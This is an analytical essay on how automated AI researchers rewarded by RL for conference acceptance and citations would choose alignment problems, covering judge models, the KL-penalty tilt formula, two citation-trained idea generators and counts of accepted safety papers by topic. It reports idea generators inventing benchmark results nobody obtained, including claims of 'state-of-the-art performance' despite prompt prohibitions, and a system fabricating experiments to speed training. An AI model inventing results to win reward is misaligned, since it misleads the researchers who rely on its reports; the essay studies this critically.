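# Which alignment problems automated researchers would learn to pursue if rewarded for acceptance and citations

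## How acceptance and citations could become a training reward

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses, plans or carries out research with little human help. Developers can train such a system by reinforcement learning, which has the system produce many outputs and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the output and assign the reward. Most research can't be checked this way, and several groups have turned instead to forms of recognition that human researchers compete for, mainly conference acceptance and citations. A training signal based on these is a recognition reward.

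Suppose a developer lets an automated researcher work on any problem in AI alignment, and rewards it when conferences accept its papers and other researchers cite them. Which problems would it learn to choose?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some researchers write inputs that break a model's safeguards, then build defences against them. Others train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out how it produces an output, and researchers in agent foundations study, mostly through mathematics, what it means for a system to have goals. Some of these problems yield a table of scores within weeks, while others may take several years to yield an argument, or yield nothing.

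### Peer review and citations

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, especially NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages. Reviewers grade its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the reply with an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers), and the area chair recommends a decision.

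An overall score of 6 requires "exceptionally strong evaluation", and "limited evaluation" is the standard example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. Reviewers read the criteria differently if authors label their paper as theory or as a risky idea with preliminary results, though the handbook says the bar for risky ideas "is expected to be high". The handbook also tells area chairs that not every paper needs extensive experiments, and acknowledges that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". So the organisers know about the bias and push against it, but how far they succeed is an empirical question.

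NeurIPS also does not let AI agents be authors. A person has to sign the paper and take responsibility for it, so an automated researcher could be rewarded for a real acceptance only if that person decided to submit the paper.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over all the years after publication. Raw counts favour old papers and crowded fields, so training on them requires correcting for both. Tong and colleagues compare only papers from the same field and period. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, divide the count by the paper's age and sort the result into five bands, from at most about 0.3 citations a year up to 40 or more. They call the measure noisy but scalable. It is also slow because citations take time to accumulate. Their newest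 papers date from December 2024, and they collected the counts in March 2026.

### Three places where a problem can lose

The expected reward for one attempt at a problem is, roughly, a product:

expected reward = chance of finishing a paper × chance of acceptance once finished × expected citations once accepted

As an illustration, suppose that 80% of attempts at a problem end in a finished paper, conferences accept 30% of the finished papers, and an accepted paper collects 10 citations. An attempt is then worth an average of 2.4 citations. If any one of the three factors falls to a quarter of its value, the attempt is worth 0.6, even if the other two stay the same. A problem is less likely to yield a finished paper if it depends on a theorem that may never be proved. Reviewers who look for strong evaluation may reject an argument without experiments, even if it is finished and correct.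 And an accepted paper on a question that only a dozen people study will collect few citations, because few people are writing papers that could cite it.

The importance of the problem affects this product only to the extent that reviewers and citing authors respond to it, which they sometimes do.

The product is a simplification. Researchers also cite preprints that no conference has accepted, so a rejected paper can still earn reward from citations, and a developer might add a fixed reward for acceptance. The acceptance rate also depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4% among all valid submissions, but the rate was 39% among papers that stayed in the process until a decision. Even so, a low value at one stage lowers the total reward.

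### Why anyone would use such a reward

There is a good case for rewarding acceptance and citations, starting with the lack of good alternatives. Automatic checking needs a right answer, a unit test or a formal proof, which Tong and colleagues point out makes it hard to apply to open-ended work such as proposing a research idea. Paying people to compare ideas is expensive and captures the tastes of whoever was hired. Kale and colleagues argue that earlier idea-generating systems mostly aimed at novelty, clarity or feasibility, which a reader can judge on the spot but may have little to do with whether anyone later uses the idea.

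Recognition, by contrast, already exists in large quantities. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 pairs of papers from a pool of 2.1 million with known citation counts, and ICLR gathered 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for a single conference. Recognition is also hard to get. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives an acceptance rate of 24.52%, close to ICLR's, so about three quarters of submissions fail. And recognition comes from many people who mostly do not know each other, so what one person overlooks should have little effect.

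That last claim deserves less weight, because averaging removes errors that differ from reviewer to reviewer but keeps any preference that most of them share, such as one for papers with a benchmark table. Language models also write some of the reviews. ICLR ran two detectors of machine-written text on every review and alerted area chairs to those that both marked as entirely machine-written. A reward trained on such reviews would partly reflect the preferences of the models that wrote them.

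### Judges

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of thousands of outputs, and no conference will review that many drafts during a training run. Developers therefore train a second model, called a judge, on papers whose acceptance decisions or citation counts are known, so that it can predict these outcomes for new ideas. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several candidate ideas, the judge scores or ranks them, and the update makes the higher-rated candidates more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

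Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built an early version of such a reward, based on acceptance. They trained a judge on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. A second model wrote three papers for each list of references, the judge scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers became a training pair. The judge's average error in predicting a paper's score was about 27% lower than that of individual human reviewers, which gives some support to the idea that a model can estimate reviewers' consensus more accurately than a single reviewer can. The judge gave the trained writing model's papers an average score of 5.36, against 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. But the same judge had supplied the training signal, so the score mainly shows that the writing model learned to produce papers the judge rates highly.

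*AlphaResearch* (2025) trained a judge on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024. The judge classified unseen ideas from 2025 correctly 72% of the time, more often than the human annotators it was compared with, and the system uses it to discard weak ideas before working on them. Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge predicts citations instead.

Using a judge removes one of the reward's three parts, the chance of finishing the work, because the judge usually reads a proposal or draft before anyone has done the work. Weng and colleagues went further and had their model fabricate its experimental results to speed up training. Every experiment then succeeds, so a problem is not penalised even if nine in ten real attempts at it would fail. Rewarding real acceptances would restore the missing part and favour problems that reliably end in a paper, so the two designs could lead to rather different research.

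### How far the shares move

Left alone, reinforcement learning would pour all effort into whatever scores highest. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes the average reward minus β times the drift, where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty and the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new share / old share) under the new shares. The best solution has a simple form:

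new share ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each new share is the old share times its factor, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of this rule using calculus. At the optimum, no small transfer of share from one option to another can help, so the logarithm of each new share must equal the logarithm of the old one plus reward/β plus a constant. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the same result without calculus and traces it through statistical physics and control theory to the training of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

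Suppose an automated researcher starts with half its effort on each of two problems, with expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The rewards affect the split only through their difference, 0.2. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the shares by exp(2), about 7.4, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(4), about 55, and the split becomes 98% to 2%. These rewards and values of β are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment problems. But a moderate difference in reward can become a large difference in effort, and halving β squares the factor.

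The systems in the literature use weaker penalties than the example. Kale and colleagues set β at 0.01, and Tong and colleagues set it at 0.001 for their idea generator. I think it would be misleading to put these values straight into the formula, which would then eliminate the lower-scoring problem entirely. Both groups rescale rewards within each batch of candidates, which puts their β on a different scale, and the formula describes training that reaches the optimum, while real runs stop earlier. Weng and colleagues used a training method with no reference to a starting model, so the formula does not describe their system.

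The example's second simplification is to treat each problem as one option with one reward. In practice a problem contains many possible ideas, and its new share is the sum of theirs. Because the exponential grows so fast, at small β a problem's few best-scoring ideas affect its share much more than its average reward does. A topic where most ideas score poorly but a few score very well could therefore gain share.

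### What the starting model brings

A reward's tilt is the change in shares it produces. Tilt may not be the reason an automated researcher spends nearly all its time on popular problems, because the formula also includes the old share, which may already have been high. A language model learns about alignment from what people have written, so its first suggestions very likely lean towards the topics with the most papers.

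Suppose the starting model puts 90% of its effort on a popular problem and 10% on an unpopular one. If both earn the same reward, training leaves the split unchanged, so the imbalance comes from the starting model rather than the reward. With the earlier reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the popular problem and β = 0.1, the split becomes about 98.5% to 1.5%. At the same β, the unpopular problem would need a reward about 0.22 higher than the popular one's to receive equal effort. A problem that the starting model never proposes stays at zero under any reward, because the formula only multiplies the starting share. Separating the influence of the reward from that of the starting model requires comparing the model's choices before and after training. No experiment has yet done this for alignment topics.

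### Choosing a problem and choosing a method

The model often doesn't decide what to work on, though everything so far assumes that it does. A recognition reward can affect problem choice (what question to work on) or method choice (how to work on a question that somebody else has set), with different consequences.

Kale and colleagues train a model to choose how to pursue a research goal it is given. Training compares each idea the model proposes only with other ideas for the same goal, so it does not push the model away from goals on which every idea scores badly. Whoever writes the list of goals decides how much effort each one gets, and a laboratory that wanted neglected problems studied could add them to the list. The reward might still make the work on those problems worse by favouring the most citable approach over the one most likely to answer the question.

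Tong and colleagues give the model more freedom. They prompt it with the title and abstract of an existing paper and ask for a follow-up idea, which may improve the original method, apply it to another field, or "even introduce entirely new problems and approaches". The reward can therefore also affect which problem the model chooses, at least among problems related to the starting paper.

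## Two systems already trained on citations

Two groups have already trained models with a reward based on citations. Tong and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, first released their work in March 2026. Kale and colleagues, at TCS Research in India, released a preprint dated September 2026. Each group trained a judge model on citation counts, then used it to reward a second model that writes research ideas.

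### A judge trained on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues paired papers from arXiv, a public server for research in physics, mathematics and computer science. The papers in each pair came from the same subcategory and roughly the same time, and the more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations would be kept, but not one with 100 and 75. Of the 720,341 pairs, 83% came from physics and only about 10% from computer science. This seems to matter little for computer science papers, since a judge trained only on computer science scored 82.7% on them and the judge trained on all fields scored 83.5%.

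The judge is a language model from Alibaba's openly released Qwen3 family. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It does this eight times for each pair, receiving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Its training includes no explanation of what makes a paper citable, so it can learn from any feature of the text that correlates with citations, including the topic.

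The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge had not seen in training, with wider gaps of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and scores only if it is right both times, so random guessing would give 25%. Training raised the accuracy of the larger judge, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. It reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are later than all of its training pairs, so what it learned lasts at least a year.

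It also reached 88.5% on pairs of ICLR submissions, where the task was to pick the one with the higher review scores. That is impressive for a model trained only on citations, but these pairs were much easier to judge than borderline submissions. The group removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then drew the pairs from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Still, a citation judge could probably serve as a rough acceptance judge. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong (2026) fine-tuned models directly on journals' publication decisions.

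Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had only learned to recognise well-known research groups or popular topics. To control for research group, they used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subcategory. To control for topic, they used 245 pairs rated as similar in topic by an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. Across the two sets and two sizes of judge, training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge has learned more than fame and broad topic. The gains on the main test were larger, at 13.0 and 19.2 points, as expected if topic explained part of the accuracy, although the sets also differ in difficulty. Two papers can also pass the similarity filter while addressing different problems.

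The group also published some of the judge's written reasoning, which explicitly mentions a topic's popularity. In one example, the judge compared the technical report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a paper that used computer-checked proofs to verify part of a learning system. The two papers appeared a day apart in the same subcategories. The judge picked the Kimi report, describing its field as a "trending and highly competitive area" and the other paper's as "niche but important". The Kimi report did receive more citations. Tong and colleagues count this as a success because the judge followed the community's interests "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

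A model's written reasoning does not necessarily determine its answer. But the example shows why making the judge more accurate would not solve the problem for alignment. If researchers cite fashionable topics more, a more accurate judge will reward those topics more reliably.

The judge doesn't always choose the paper on the more popular topic, though. In another published pair, it chose a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, a topic clearly relevant to safety, over an overview of YOLOv11, a popular system for finding objects in images. Its stated reason was that a new benchmark, a new method and a broad evaluation were all "highly citable contributions". This time it was wrong, because the overview had more citations.

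### An idea generator that competes with itself

The idea generator receives the title and abstract of a seed paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge then compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The judge's prompt leaves out the dates and has it assume that both papers appear at the same time. Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge for this stage, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy.

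A win rate records how often an idea wins but not by how much. If ideas on one topic had an expected 12 citations and ideas on another had 10, a perfect judge would pick the first topic in every match between them, just as it would if the numbers were 1,000 and 10. So a small but steady advantage in citations can turn into a large difference in reward. A real judge makes mistakes, especially when two ideas are close, which reduces the effect. It is hard to know how this judge rates close pairs, because the group removed them from its training data.

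After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its starting version 81.5% of the time on seed papers from the same months as the training set, and 83.0% of the time on later ones. If training had changed nothing, the figure would be about 50%. A generator trained the same way but with an untrained judge won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. The untrained judge had never learned from citation data, but it was also asked which idea would be cited more. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came without training the judge on citation data, which added another 8.5 to 12.5 points.

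A laboratory that wants to avoid a recognition reward could therefore end up with something close to one just by asking a language model which ideas have the most potential impact.

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided these contests by majority vote. They received the same prompt as the judge, so the win rates measure how far language models agree about what researchers would cite. Tong and colleagues checked the panel against papers with known citation counts, and its majority was right 84.4% of the time. That supports the panel's verdicts on finished papers, whose abstracts contain real results, but not its verdicts on the generator's ideas, which no one has carried out.

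The group also compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the three panel models. The generator won 54.2% of these contests on average, up from 30.3% for its starting version, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. The same three models voted again, so each voted on contests between its own ideas and the generator's.

### Ideas for a goal that someone else has set

Kale and colleagues object that Tong and colleagues compare papers with different aims. They argue that a judge trained that way can come to depend on how popular a topic is or on how an abstract phrases its results. They instead had a language model read about 100,000 computer science papers and describe each paper's goal in around 100 words and, separately, its idea for reaching that goal in around 200. They instructed the model to leave out results and comparisons with earlier work.

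The judge reads both descriptions and predicts which of the five citation bands the paper falls into. It named the right band 48.0% of the time, and 90.6% of its answers fell in the right band or one next to it. The bands are nearly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-5 scored 27.7% without training. The predicted band is converted to a reward of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5.

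Half of the papers went to the judge and half to the generator, so that the generator could not exploit the judge's memory of particular papers. The generator first learned to imitate the ideas in about 35,000 papers. It then wrote four ideas for each goal, and these were compared only with each other. If the judge put all four in the same band, whether the lowest or the highest, that goal had no effect on the update.

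To evaluate the result, the group gave three OpenAI models 7,472 goals, each with the real paper's idea and one from the generator. A generated idea counted as impactful only if the evaluator expected its scientific contribution to match or exceed the real idea's.

| Evaluator | Starting model | After imitation | After the citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
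| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the rewarded model's ideas, so the ideas seem to have improved, at least as far as language models can judge. But GPT-4.1 accepted four times as many of them as GPT-5.1 did, so the claim that half are impactful depends almost entirely on which evaluator one trusts. Imitating real papers lowered the majority figure, which suggests that the later improvement came from the reward and not from seeing more human research.

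The evaluation has an advantage over a contest about citations because its prompt also covered relevance, technical soundness and feasibility. But nobody tried any of the ideas here either.

### Results that nobody obtained

One of the published samples concerns face anti-spoofing, the task of telling a live face from a photograph or a mask. The prompt prohibited discussing performance and using phrases such as "state-of-the-art". The rewarded model nevertheless described a system called MAViT and claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", with far fewer labelled examples than earlier methods needed. Nobody had built MAViT or run an experiment. The idea still counted as impactful, which Kale and colleagues attribute to its detailed components, without mentioning the invented result.

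The citation reward may not be what caused the model to claim benchmark results. For the same goal, the starting model described a method and claimed no such results, but the version trained only to imitate papers already wrote that its framework "demonstrates a comprehensive enhancement". Perhaps the model learned this from descriptions that still contained some results after extraction, and the reward then strengthened the habit. One sample isn't enough to tell, and the group does not report how often such claims occur.

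Invented results are closer to normal behaviour in Tong and colleagues' system. They prompt the model for a title and abstract like those of a typical academic paper, and abstracts usually report findings. The published samples from both before and after training therefore describe improvements on mathematics and programming tasks that no one has measured.

The reward could encourage this because the judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, where strong results go with more citations. In the Kimi example, the judge's reasoning gave weight to the report's claim to match OpenAI's o1 model. A generator can write a similar claim without achieving the result.

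When results are invented, as in CycleResearcher, picking a hard problem carries no risk, but a generator can still do better on problems where success is easy to describe convincingly. For example, it is much easier to invent a persuasive reduction in successful attacks than an equally persuasive result about what it means for a system to have goals.

### How well the topic alone predicts citations

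Kale and colleagues also trained some much simpler models that use only how often words occur in the descriptions. One of them, a logistic regression, predicted the right citation band 34.5% of the time from the goal alone, 35.6% from the idea alone and 36.2% from both. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so the goal alone, which reflects the choice of problem, gave about nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that the model achieved with both.

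In a crude model based on word counts, a paper's goal predicts its citations nearly as well as its method does. This comparison is limited because a description of a goal may reveal the method or the period, and because word counts miss most of what makes an idea good. The full judge does much better, at 48.0%, but there is no goal-only version of it for comparison.

*TastyBench*, an early research update from December 2025, by contrast holds the topic almost fixed. The team collected papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept 38 that proposed improvements to the algorithms. A language model summarised each paper without its results. Other models then compared the summaries in pairs, and the team checked the resulting ranking against how quickly the papers gained citations in their first 15 months.

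Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which were not trained for the task, all did badly, even when the prompt said that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. The sample of 38 papers is small, and the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of research taste.

Tong and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result, but on a test that was easier in several ways. Without any special training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on their main test and 87.5% on computer science papers, the latter better than their own trained judge. The gaps in citations were large, the abstracts included results, and a pair could contain papers on quite different topics. GPT-5.4 is also a newer model and may have remembered which papers became well known.

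Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated them. Together with the word-count models, though, the results suggest that language models predict citations well when they can see which topic is popular or which result is strong, and poorly when they have to compare ideas on a single topic without seeing results. If that is right, a recognition reward gives a model a clearer signal about which problem to choose than about how to solve it. It then matters a great deal whether the system's design lets the model choose its own problem.

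### Where problem choice enters

Because papers are paired by field and time, an alignment paper isn't compared with one in particle physics, but it can be compared with other machine learning papers. arXiv has no subcategory for alignment, so alignment researchers post under machine learning, artificial intelligence, language or security, among thousands of papers on other subjects. A pair can therefore contain an interpretability paper and a paper on a new training algorithm, and the judge learns which of the two subjects researchers cite more.

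Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their fields are coarse and suggest that finer groups would give better pairs. A separate group for alignment would help alignment as a whole, but papers on attack and defence would still compete with papers on agent foundations within it.

The seed papers also favor popular topics, before the judge has scored anything. Tong and colleagues trained the generator on 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, so a question on which nobody wrote a highly cited paper never appears as a starting point. A developer could fix this by choosing other seeds. The choice of seeds also limits what we can learn from the experiment, because nobody has seen how this reward affects follow-ups to an obscure paper.

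The generator can move to a different problem even within a single seed. For one published seed about financial reasoning, the starting model proposed a system that would notice missing information and ask for it, with a penalty for speculative answers. The trained model proposed a system that would adapt to live market data. All three panel members preferred the trained model's idea, and GPT-5.2's stated reason was that it addressed a "currently high-interest problem".

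Many people in AI safety would probably have preferred the first. But two samples from the same model would also differ, and the group chose which examples to print, so they show only that the design permits such a change.

Kale and colleagues do not match papers by field. A paper with 4 citations a year lands in the second-lowest band and one with 20 lands in the second-highest, even if each is the best recent work on its topic. Their judge would give the first a reward of 1.25 and the second 3.75. If a developer used this judge to choose between goals, the more popular topic would get the full 2.5-point advantage.

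The training avoids this by comparing only ideas that share a goal, but fashion can still affect the choice of method. In a sample about classifying emergency messages, the starting model proposed a fairly standard text classifier. The rewarded model added images, a retrieval component and a safeguard against hallucinations. These are all popular subjects in recent research, but that doesn't show they would help emergency services.

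Neither paper reports how its training changed the mix of topics, in alignment or any other field. The final mix alone would not reveal the change, because the starting model may already have produced ideas on a narrow range of topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared model-written ideas with human papers and found that the models' ideas cluster around particular patterns and are less varied than the human papers.

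Tong and colleagues already have most of what a proper measurement would need: the starting generator, a version trained with an untrained judge, and a version trained with the citation judge. Someone could give all three the same famous and obscure alignment papers as seeds and sort the resulting ideas by problem. Comparing the starting generator with the citation-trained version would measure how the whole reward shifts the choice of problems, and comparing the two trained versions would measure how much of that shift comes from citation data.

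## The safety papers that leading conferences accepted, 2019 to 2026

Until someone makes that measurement, the closest evidence for alignment is what people have already published. A dataset from July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, then assigned each of them one of 17 topics. Here, "the accepted record" means these 2,328 papers.

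Most of the accepted safety papers are recent. The conferences accepted 9 in 2019 (0.3% of all accepted papers), 48 in 2022 (1.0%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their accepted papers.

| Topic | What the papers study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a network produces its outputs | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people want | 457 | 19.6% |
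| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities that could do serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
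| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of trouble | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | The theory of goals and agency | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm an uncooperative model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
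| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems' own interests matter | 2 | 0.1% |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers, and the eleven smallest account for about 11%. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

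The small counts are sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier had mislabeled 1% of the other 53,466 papers as safety papers, it would have added 535 papers, almost a quarter of the record. The compilers published their prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check individual cases, but they gave no error rate when they announced the dataset. They also left out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which they say make up a large part of safety research. So the nine papers on control are only the ones that these three conferences accepted.

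### What a model could learn from the counts

The record contains 24 interpretability papers for every paper on agent foundations. An automated researcher that started with the same proportions would put 24 times as much effort into interpretability as into agent foundations before receiving any reward. At β = 0.1, agent foundations would need an expected reward 0.32 higher than interpretability's to receive equal effort.

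A real starting model may lean less strongly toward the topics common in accepted papers, because its training data also includes preprints and blog posts that aren't in the conference record. A developer could test this by asking the model to propose an alignment problem a thousand times and sorting the answers by topic.

The counts matter more directly when developers train on the papers themselves. Kale and colleagues' generator first imitated published ideas, and Tong and colleagues' generator started from published seed papers. In a random sample of 100 seeds from the accepted papers, about 28 would be on interpretability and one on agent foundations. About two in three such samples would contain no papers on control.

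A judge trained on accepted and rejected papers learns how often papers on a topic are accepted, so its training would not lead it to reward a topic just for being common. Having few papers can still hurt a topic indirectly, because the judge has to extrapolate from other topics, as it would for model organisms, which have only five accepted papers.

### Rarely submitted or often rejected

A topic can be rare among accepted papers because reviewers reject it or because few people submit papers on it. Telling these apart requires the number of submissions on the topic. This can be counted for ICLR, which publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers. But two searches of arXiv found no current acceptance rate for any topic in the table, though someone may have published one elsewhere.

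*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to how much acceptance rates differ by topic. It sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 by topic. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. The average was 30.4%.

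If interpretability had the highest of these acceptance rates and agent foundations the lowest, the difference would account for a factor of 2.5, and interpretability would still need almost ten times as many submissions to reach 24 to 1. If the two topics had received equal numbers of submissions and interpretability had been accepted at the average rate, that ratio would require an acceptance rate of just over 1% for agent foundations. I therefore think agent foundations has so few accepted papers mostly because few were submitted, although the 146 topics exclude very small ones, whose rates could lie outside this range.

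The conferences may still be partly responsible, because researchers who expect a rejection may never submit. An automated researcher rewarded for acceptance could also learn not to submit papers it expects to be rejected.

Papers on fast-growing topics are also accepted more often. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics with ten established ones that were growing slowly or shrinking. In 2025, the fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5%, compared with 27.5% for the others. The gap narrowed in 2026, when the rates were 32.5% and 24.6%. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of papers on test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it answers, rose from 34 to 323, while their acceptance rate fell from 55.9% to 37.5%.

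New topics may attract stronger work, or a high acceptance rate may draw the submissions that make a topic grow quickly. In either case, a reward trained on the 2025 decisions would have favored fast-growing topics more strongly than the 2026 decisions did.

Review scores do not explain all of the difference in acceptance rates between topics. Among 2026 papers with an average score near 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. The evidence that topic matters beyond the score is statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.028 in a strict version of the test). Xu and colleagues also stress that papers with equal scores need not be equally good. Either way, a judge trained on scores, like Weng and colleagues', would learn somewhat different preferences from one trained on final decisions.

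The few figures related to safety conflict with each other. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped the submissions to ICLR 2020 by subject and found the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, for black-box adversarial attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. That percentage equals 8 out of 15, so the group may have contained only 15 submissions.

ICLR 2024 had a submission area called societal considerations, which covered fairness, safety and privacy. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) lists 535 papers in this area, apparently counting submissions. Xu and colleagues name it as one of three areas that fared worst that year, but warn that the labels may have been ambiguous. This is only weak evidence that safety papers were at a disadvantage, because the area also included fairness and privacy, and authors could file safety papers elsewhere.

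Acceptance also seems to be a poor predictor of which papers later change the direction of research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) measured how much the work citing a paper differs from the work the paper built on. Across ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (0.005 at most), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average. The comparison omits many rejected papers because they were never posted on arXiv, which may make the rejected group look better than it was.

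### Citations follow laboratories too

The record of accepted papers includes no citation counts, and its compilers list citation analysis as future work. The closest figures found compare institutions, not safety topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies had about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22. For safety and reliability work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

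Company research increasingly concentrates on alignment training and on testing models before release, which makes it harder to infer a topic's appeal from its citations. A citation judge given only a title and abstract could attribute citations to a paper's topic when they came from the fame of its laboratory.

### How much depends on the definition of safety

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 6.1% in the accepted record. Interpretability was again the largest topic, with 761 of the 2,182 safety papers, while agent foundations had 37. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together made up 25% of the safety papers in both Silva's count and the accepted record.

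The counts agree less well for small topics. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, while the accepted record has 55, perhaps partly because the record includes 2026.

The agreement on the large topics is weaker support than it looks, since Silva used almost the same four classes and newer models from the same DeepSeek family. But Silva also checked a sample with Gemma 4, from a different family, and it assigned the same broad group of topics as DeepSeek 85% of the time. So the sorting probably isn't a quirk of one model, if one accepts the definitions.

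The share of papers counted as safety depends on the definition. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences for keywords about the harms of generative AI. It classed about 12% of the 2025 papers as safety, up from about 9% in 2022. The largest groups dealt with information hazards, mainly false or misleading output, and with discrimination and hate speech. The accepted record has separate classes for truthfulness and fairness, so most of these papers would fall outside its safety class.

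The definition also affects the trend and which topics appear neglected. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share grew by about a third in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count and about sixfold in the accepted record. Chalkidis and Søgaard categorize papers by harm, so they have no category for agent foundations, and the topics they find neglected are addiction and the loss of human skills. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. The two suggest, based on their own impressions, that researchers prefer harms that are easy to identify and problems where they expect quick progress.

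Even counts that find similar shares of safety papers can include different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 safety papers among 102,329, or 2.8%, close to the 3.1% in Silva's count. But when Silva matched 1,882 of those safety papers to the dataset behind that count, only 27% were classed as safety there. Most of the rest were classed as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly, including robustness and explanation methods for all kinds of models.

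A developer who filters training data for "AI safety" has to make the same choice, perhaps without noticing, and that choice would carry over to the automated researcher.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

The share of accepted papers about safety rose from one in 300 in 2019 to one in 12 in 2026, which is good news for anyone who hopes ordinary conferences will reward safety work. Topics such as monitoring and scheming, which were almost absent in the early years, now have dozens of papers.

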